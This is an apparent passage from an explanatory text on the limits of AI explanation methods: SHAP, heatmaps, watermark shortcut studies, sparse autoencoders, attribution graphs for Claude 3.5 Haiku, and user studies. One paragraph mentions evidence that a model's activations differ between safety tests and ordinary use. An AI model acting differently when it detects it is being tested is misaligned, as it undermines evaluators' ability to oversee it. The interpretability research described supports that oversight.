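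Linear here describes the method and not the model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Imagine that a user sees only the scores and has to say whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Let a be the probability that she answers correctly for the rising model on which she does worst, and b the same for falling models. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1

Flipping a coin reaches this limit, with a and b both at one half. Always answering "rises" also reaches it, with a = 1 and b = 0.

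A model with one feature shows why. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, so that completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Each model below consists of straight lines:

| Model | Output at 0 | Shape | Output at 1 | Score | Near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Rises steadily | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| B | 0 | Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| C | 5 | Falls to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then equals x | 1 | −4 | Rises |

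A and B have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input, so a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output. A and C behave identically near the input but have very different scores. In a similar model with an output of 1 at the baseline, a feature that matters locally would get a score of zero.

The same construction works with more features. If the output depends on only one of them, the two properties give the others a score of zero. Completeness then makes the remaining feature's score equal to the output minus the average output over the baseline. One can give this score any value by changing the function far from the input, without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

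The theorem requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to vary in this way. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, so the theorem doesn't apply to Ana's first bank, where the scores correctly show the direction in which each feature moves the output.

The theorem covers any question about how the output responds to a feature near a given input. One application is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some figure. Another is checking whether the output depends on a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Shapley values close to zero don't, in general, show that a feature has no effect, and Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for drawing that conclusion about how certain entry criteria affected a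 trial's estimated benefit.

The limit a + b ≤ 1 concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test inputs, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attribution score showed which direction raised the output, and whether it identified features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

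SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. But the image tests changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely has much effect, so they are weak evidence about larger features such as a watermark.

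Gradients can do better because they depend only on the model's behaviour at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, a gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from those that don't. It can fail for larger changes, as it did for the flattened curve in "How features are scored".

Their alternative is to run the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters, one tries random values within the range of interest and checks whether the output ever changes. This never produces a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any real effect must be visible over a stretch of values and not just at one point. If each random value has a probability p of landing in that stretch, n values find the effect with probability

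1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 20 per cent chance of revealing an effect, 11 runs will find it more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by over 1 per cent. Running a loan model that many times is practical, but testing every pixel of a photograph this way is infeasible, so the user would need to suspect a small region already.

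The theorem implies that even correctly calculated SHAP values can be a poor guide for deciding what to change.

### Random weights and a horse's watermark

Researchers had doubts about heatmaps before these proofs. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels. If the heatmap looks much the same after either change, it can't depend on what the network learned.

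Heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces sharper pictures, gave nearly the same heatmap even after much of the network had been randomised, and the result resembled the output of an edge detector. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still describe them badly.

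The best-known success for heatmaps came a year later. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to an image classifier that recognised horses. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches, not a neural network. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often on pictures of horses than on others. The researchers concluded that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

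*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the experiment with a deep neural network trained on the same kind of photographs. It used a version of LRP that calculates a range of relevance scores for each pixel, and the watermark stood out even at the low end of the range. The paper takes this as confirmation of the shortcut. This reasonably addresses the worry that a single heatmap might be a fluke, but it doesn't show that the watermark would not have stood out if the network had not relied on it.

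### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison. Two of the four researchers, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe, had earlier proposed that only features associated with the target should count as important. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and created three training conditions:

- Class-dependent: a translucent watermark appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats.
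- Class-independent: the same watermark appears on half of each.
- Absent: no picture has a watermark.

For each condition they trained networks on five different splits of the data, with five random starting points per split. The table gives the probability that a network assigns a higher dog score to a random dog than to a random cat:

| Watermarks in training | Tested on class-dependent watermarks | Tested on class-independent watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
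|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Class-independent | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the performance of networks trained with class-dependent watermarks fell sharply once the watermark stopped indicating a dog, which shows that they had used it as a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues then took 1,440 test pictures, made a copy of each with a watermark and one without, and ran five attribution methods on both. They measured relative importance as

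(average importance of a pixel in the watermark area) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole image)

If heatmaps reveal shortcuts, this ratio should be much higher for networks that learned the shortcut. Instead, it was about 2 for pictures with a watermark and about 1 for pictures without one, whichever condition the network had trained in. The next table shows how much of the variance in relative importance each factor explained:

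| Method | Watermark in the test picture | Class-dependent or class-independent training | Absent or class-independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 17% |

The first column pools all three training conditions, and the other two compare pairs of conditions. The largest factor by far was whether the picture contained a watermark. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave a similar result. Novelty also seems to matter, because networks trained without watermarks gave them the most importance. Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture made little difference.

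Clark and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning that the methods highlight whatever is bright or sharply outlined. To separate brightness from edges, they reversed the colour coding, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 lightest. This left the pictures and the networks' performance essentially unchanged, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the bright watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance.

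Part of this reversal probably comes from using zero as the baseline. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply gradients by each pixel's distance from that baseline. Zero is black under the normal coding and white under the reversed one, so reversing the coding moves a bright watermark from far from the baseline to close to it. LRP-ε would behave similarly for some networks, where it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. A different baseline might weaken the effect.

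In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 pictures. They had darkened or brightened some of the pictures as a whole, either by class or regardless of class. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to lightness only when it had been linked to the class in training.

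These results seriously weaken the horse watermark as evidence that heatmaps can expose shortcuts, although Clark and colleagues tested neural networks, not the older kind of classifier used in the horse study. A bright watermark would probably have stood out in the heatmap whether or not the classifier relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues may well have been right that their classifier did rely on it, since the watermark was more common on horses and the cat-and-dog networks used a similar link when one was present.

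The experiment also doesn't show that these heatmaps are unfaithful in every case. It compares importance with how the networks were trained, not with how much each network's output changes when a watermark appears. A network trained with class-independent watermarks may use watermark pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it, as with the suppressors in "Features the model uses that are unrelated to what it predicts". In a network trained without watermarks, a watermark may disrupt the predictions, and the last row of the performance table suggests this happened to some extent. A faithful heatmap could highlight the watermark in both cases.

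Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score. The watermark should push the output towards "dog" in a network that had learned the shortcut, but should favour neither animal in the others, so signed scores might have separated the networks better. They also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings, and did not control how much importance the animals received.

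A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark to recognise dogs can test this without a heatmap. She can add the watermark to pictures of cats and count how many the network then labels as dogs. She can also remove it from pictures of dogs and count how many the network no longer recognises. She first has to notice the watermark, though, and a heatmap can help with that as long as she treats it as a suggestion of what to test.

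## Explaining a network by units inside it

The faithfulness measures in the previous section compare only outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead explain a neural network's outputs through its internal units and the connections between them. A large network has too many units to list, so researchers still have to choose a few, and that choice can mislead in some of the same ways as a choice of input features.

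### Neurons, directions and circuits

The obvious unit is the single neuron, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three concepts. Text about cats produces the activations (1, 0), text about loans (0, 1) and text about Texas (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both cats and Texas, so its activation alone doesn't show which of them the text is about.

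A sparse autoencoder looks for directions like these three instead of neurons. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few directions at a time. If h is an activation, dᵢ is a direction and aᵢ is the strength of that direction (never negative), training minimises the average of

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the error and the second is a penalty like the lasso's. The activation (0.7, 0.7) could be Texas at strength 1, or cats and loans at strength 0.7 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for Texas. Texas is usually the right interpretation if texts rarely mention cats and loans together. But a letter about borrowing money for a cat's operation might also produce (0.7, 0.7), and the autoencoder would wrongly encode it as Texas.

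Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards an autoencoder only for rebuilding activations from few directions. The directions need not mean anything to people, so someone has to name them afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most. Researchers call these directions features, but they are internal units, not parts of the input.

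A circuit is a set of units and connections that carries out a task inside the network. Finding one requires knowing how units affect one another as well as what each unit responds to.

### Active, correlated or influential

A researcher may pick a unit because it is highly active, because it correlates with a concept, or because changing it changes the output. These criteria often select different units.

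Activity is the easiest to measure, but it can mislead badly, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, and collected the sentences from different datasets that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

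Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how anyone had chosen the sentences. For each set, two annotators had to agree that it contained a pattern:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| They most activate a neuron | 80% |
| They lie furthest along a random direction | 82% |
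| At random | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear theme among a unit's top examples is poor evidence that the unit represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction in a dataset therefore tend to resemble each other, and they will form a different cluster in another dataset.

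They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may not be subject to the illusion, partly because its examples for each neuron come from at least two sources. It also studies only neurons that promote a particular next word. This restriction is the better defence because it depends on the neurons' effect on the output, not just on what activates them.

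Labels based on correlation can be wrong even when the data are varied. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that researchers at the AI company Anthropic first took to represent sums ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A unit for harmful requests, for example, can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every text that might activate it.

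Attribution scores are another way to choose units. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores find the units that influence a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 units:

1. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the units whether a film review was positive.
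2. They kept 116 units that a linear probe used and that were active in at least 5 per cent of reviews.
3. They used SHAP to score each unit's contribution to a probe's prediction, averaged over 2,000 reviews.
4. They raised each unit's activation inside GPT-2 and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. Agreement on importance ignores the sign of the effect.

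| Score | Agreement on importance | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| SHAP on a small neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.41 |

SHAP only weakly indicated which units mattered and did not reliably indicate whether they made the text more positive or more negative. Its scores agreed much better with those of two gradient-based methods (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe) than any of the three methods' scores agreed with the measured effects. Agreement among attribution methods was therefore not evidence that they had found the influential units.

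However, the test puts SHAP at a disadvantage. SHAP explained a probe, while the intervention changed GPT-2, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two. Averaging the SHAP values also makes the sign of a unit's score nearly meaningless. With a linear probe, a unit's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test reviews and in a background sample. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly due to chance. If a unit has a weight of 2 and averages 0.48 in the test reviews, its score is −0.04 when the background averages 0.50, but +0.04 when the background averages 0.46. This probably explains why the plain weights were so much better at predicting direction.

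A separate test removed units and scored each review individually. Counting only active units, SHAP's agreement on direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other, which is better than with averaged scores but still weak. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. SHAP identified the units that changed when a sentence gained an emotional clause (0.79, where chance is 0.5), but not those that changed when it lost its one emotional word (0.52).

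Changing a unit and observing the output gives the most direct evidence that the unit matters, and is half of the mutual manipulability test from "What makes a factor worth citing". But changing millions of units one at a time would be slow, and wouldn't show how they work together.

### One attribution graph, step by step

Anthropic's circuit tracing method first predicts which units matter and then changes only those. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified Texas as an intermediate step or learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

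Language models like this one alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called MLPs, which process the information held at each word. The Anthropic researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output from what goes into it. If xₗ is the network's state at layer l, the transcoder calculates

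aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ

E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets weak activations to zero. The sum runs over every layer k up to l, so a unit at one layer can contribute directly to later ones. Training makes ŷₗ close to the MLP's real output while keeping few units active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million units, with about 235 active at each word or word fragment, and a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

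A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without much confidence. The best replacement chose the same next word as the original for 50 per cent of these prompts.

To explain the output on a single prompt, the researchers bring the replacement model closer to the original by fixing the attention patterns to those from the original's run and adding back the transcoder's error at each layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this local replacement model can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee the match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

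Each active unit becomes a node in a graph, along with the words of the prompt, the possible outputs and the corrections, which the researchers call error nodes. The edge from unit s to unit t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. A unit with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of the next unit. With attention fixed, the edges into a unit add up exactly to its total input. In the Dallas graph, units for Dallas excite units for Texas, which combine with units for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the intermediate step and the shortcut.

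Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and convert the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. An invented graph for the Dallas prompt might look like this:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| "Austin" (output) | Texas units 0.6, "say a capital" units 0.3, error 0.1 |
| Texas units | The word "Dallas" 0.75, error 0.25 |
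| "Say a capital" units | The word "capital" 0.9, error 0.1 |

A node's influence on the output is the product of the shares along each path, summed over all paths. "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45, and "capital" has 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The default rule, which is the share rule from "Cutting a ranking down to a short list", keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80 per cent of the total influence, then keeps the strongest edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

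Two scores measure how much of the graph comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to words in the prompt. In the invented graph, it is 0.45 + 0.27, or 0.72. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error, weighting each node by its influence:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.85

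In an example from the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score 0.80 before pruning. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for two small public models. Pruning lowers the scores, because everything removed then counts as error. These figures are for one prompt that the 18-layer model completes with an acronym:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
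|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can score highly without anyone understanding it, since a unit counts as explained even if nobody knows what it represents. The researchers simplify the pruned graph further by grouping related units by hand and drawing only the groups that seem interesting. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

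Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas graph by changing the units in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses something like an intermediate step, because we would not expect that answer if the model linked Dallas directly to Austin.

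### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even in the successful cases, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it. Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and answered "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph traced this answer to a unit for text following the letter B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

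In other cases, error nodes obscure the cause of a behaviour. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

A graph also shows only active units, but an inactive unit can be just as important. Haiku has units that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing why these units were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph unless someone thinks to add them.

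### Whether the replacement works like the original

The remaining problem is that the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. Šekrst and Geld compare this to studying a laboratory animal instead of the species one cares about. The transcoder learns to match the original model's activations, but two different mechanisms can produce the same activations. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Sacramento test reduces this worry, because the answer came from the original model and could have contradicted the graph. But the units the researchers changed belonged to the transcoder.

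Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how the mechanisms could differ. When a prompt ends with "Copenhagen" and the model has to supply "Denmark", a transcoder that imitates each layer separately shows a chain in which units for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthen one another. The cross-layer version replaces this chain with a few units in the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model contains such a chain.

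They also compared the graph's predictions with the effects of removing units from the original model. Across 20 prompts, the predicted and measured effects between pairs of units had a rank correlation of 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

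The researchers describe this confirmation as coarse. Their interventions nearly guarantee that a unit's direct effects will match the graph, so the informative tests are those of effects that pass through several units. They often had to push units well below zero to change the output, and in their case studies they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether many transcoder units correspond to anything in the original network. They studied 13 public transcoders, each imitating a single layer, and found that some units were near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all unit activity, depending on model size.

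The copies were also much more stable across training runs. The researchers trained transcoders of several sizes more than once, changing only the random starting point. In the smallest, with about 32,000 units, roughly 94 per cent of the neuron copies had a close match in the other run, compared with 9 per cent of the remaining units. A graph built from those remaining units might therefore reflect one training run of the transcoder more than the language model.

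This partly restores the case for explaining a network by its neurons. With a small learned correction, the 50 or so most active neurons in a layer reproduced the original model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although they were worse at rebuilding the layer's activations. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour. But transcoders were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases: the best transcoder unit responded to the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used, so these findings raise doubts about the Dallas graph without refuting it.

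### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without a replacement model, the same network may have several explanations that pass every test. Here is a small network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. It has four internal units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = x₁ + x₂
- h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

It calculates 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5(h₃ − 2h₄) and answers 1 if the total is above 0.25.

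| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Total | Total with only h₁, h₂ | Total with only h₃, h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of units gives the right answer without the other, but the two pairs use different algorithms. The circuit with h₁ and h₂ checks whether only x₁ or only x₂ is on, while the circuit with h₃ and h₄ checks whether at least one input is on but not both.

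A single unit can also have several interpretations. If we count h₃ as "on" when its value is 1 or 2, it means "at least one input is on". If we count it as "on" only when its value is 2, it means "both inputs are on". In the circuit with all four units, either interpretation fits the network's outputs.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues searched systematically for such alternatives. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates in which translating the neurons' values into logic and then applying the gates gave the same result as running the network first and then translating. They found an average of 536 such readings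 per circuit.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

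Their networks are tiny compared with language models, and they accept that the problem might be less serious in practice. Some of the circuits may also be compatible. In the four-unit network, both algorithms run at once, so a full explanation would describe both, just as one loan approval could have three minimal sufficient sets. This reply doesn't work for h₃, because it has two rival interpretations within one circuit.

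A stricter test would allow researchers to leave out only units that have no effect. It would reject both small circuits in the example because, although each gives the right answers, removing the other pair of units still lowers the total from 1 to 0.5 when exactly one input is on. Méloux and colleagues favour moving towards standards like this, which require researchers to account for everything an explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several circuits can be equally simple.

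They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and how to change it, it may not matter that another explanation does so equally well.

This is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but not for an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour. If she finds and deletes the circuit with h₁ and h₂, the network will still compute exclusive-or with h₃ and h₄. She needs to know whether another circuit can produce the same behaviour, though she doesn't need a unique explanation. This ambiguity remains even after the model is fixed, unlike the Rashomon effect, which arises when different models fit the same data.

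### Explaining from the parts or from the whole

Some philosophers see explanation by internal parts as a remedy for the weaknesses of attribution. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook object that much of explainable AI breaks the problem into separate pieces and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires this broader understanding. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes how to pursue it by dividing the network into parts, finding out what each part does, and putting the parts back together to see how they produce the behaviour.

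The remedy is incomplete because it also relies on attribution. An edge in an attribution graph is an activation multiplied by a connection strength, much like a gradient multiplied by an input, and readers see only the nodes selected by a share rule. Unlike a list of input features, the graph includes claims about intermediate steps, which researchers can test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation should be about the model itself, refer to real entities in it, trace a causal process step by step, and make claims that evidence could refute. The Dallas graph does well on the last of these conditions, because the prediction that Haiku would answer "Sacramento" could have failed. It does less well on the second, because its units belong to the transcoder, and on the third, because error nodes and fixed attention patterns interrupt the causal process. In *Mechanistic Interpretability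 Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues add that researchers should examine the assumptions behind their concepts, including what makes one way of dividing up a network better than another.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather and the mind. Meteorologists don't predict storms by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to understand could capture a large network's mechanisms, and they point to the modest results of years of work on internal units. They prefer to start with high-level patterns, such as how a network's overall activity differs between honest and dishonest answers.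 This approach is called representation engineering, and Hendrycks helped develop it.

Doubts about full explanations are well founded. Anthropic's method gives insight into about a quarter of prompts, and a single pruned graph may still have dozens of nodes. But an attribution graph only has to explain one output, not compress the whole network. Researchers can also group related units, such as those for Texas, into one node, which gives a level of description between neurons and behaviour.

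High-level patterns raise the same selection problem. Šekrst and Geld discuss evidence that a model's activations differ between safety tests and ordinary use. Changing those activations had the effects researchers expected, but the experiments didn't show whether the difference represented the model's belief that it was being tested or just the artificial style of test prompts. A pattern that separates honest from dishonest answers could be ambiguous in the same way.

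Looking inside a network can also find faults that a description of its behaviour doesn't explain. Researchers at Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into English on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Its descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt implied this. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The tool's descriptions can be wrong, but here the researchers could check the training data.

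The high-level account "the model adds the two numbers" correctly predicts that Haiku will answer 95 to 36 + 59, but it leaves out how Haiku gets there. The graph shows one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, with only the last digit wrong. The two paths give a reason to expect this error, which the high-level account does not, though they don't explain why the last digit was 8.

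## What people conclude from a short list of features

Even a correct list can mislead someone who infers too much from it. Ana's letter lists her time at address and her debt as the reasons the bank refused her. She might assume the list is complete and conclude that the model does not use income. She might also mistake association for cause and conclude that staying at her address will make her more likely to repay. A manager at the bank might find both reasons sensible and conclude that the model is sound. Researchers have tested how members of the public and data scientists use such explanations.

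### How much explanations improve decisions

The average benefit of explanations seems to be small. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a recent meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve people's decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people working with an AI system did better than the system alone, but explanations of single predictions gave no significant improvement over showing the system's confidence. According to the survey, user studies often give inconsistent results.

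Some of the inconsistency comes from differences between tasks. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify texts. People judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive in one experiment and whether product reviews were positive in the other. The table shows how much some of the explanations changed people's accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

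| Task | Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Explanation of the likelier answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Explanation of the likelier answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |

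Highlighting words helped people spot deceptive reviews, but highlighting random words helped almost as much, so most of the benefit probably didn't come from choosing the right words.

Guo and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by what people could do without help. Let R(A) be the best average score that an ideal statistician could achieve from people's unaided judgements, and R(A, Z) the best score from those judgements together with the explanation. The explanation can add at most R(A, Z) − R(A). This difference was close to zero for nearly all the sentiment explanations, but not for deception, where people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Researchers could estimate it before running a trial, although Guo and colleagues calculated it after the results were known.

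They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the output gains nothing from an explanation:

R(X, f(X), Z) = R(X, f(X))

When the question is whether a review is deceptive, the explanation can't add information about the right answer, because the method computes it from the input and the output. It can only make existing information easier for people to use. An explanation can add information when the question is whether the model is sound, because two models can give the same output for the same input and have different explanations. The bank's manager could therefore learn something from a list that even an ideal reader could not get from Ana's form and her score.

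Guo and colleagues applied the same analysis to decisions about whether to order a biopsy, using chest X-rays. LIME and SHAP explanations contained less of the relevant information than examples of other cases did. But the researchers inferred the doctors' decisions from radiology reports, so the analysis estimates how useful explanations could be and doesn't show how clinicians would use them.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

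Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people's understanding of a model more directly. They asked 3,800 online participants to estimate apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and only some participants could see its weights. The two versions were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

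In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of at least $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

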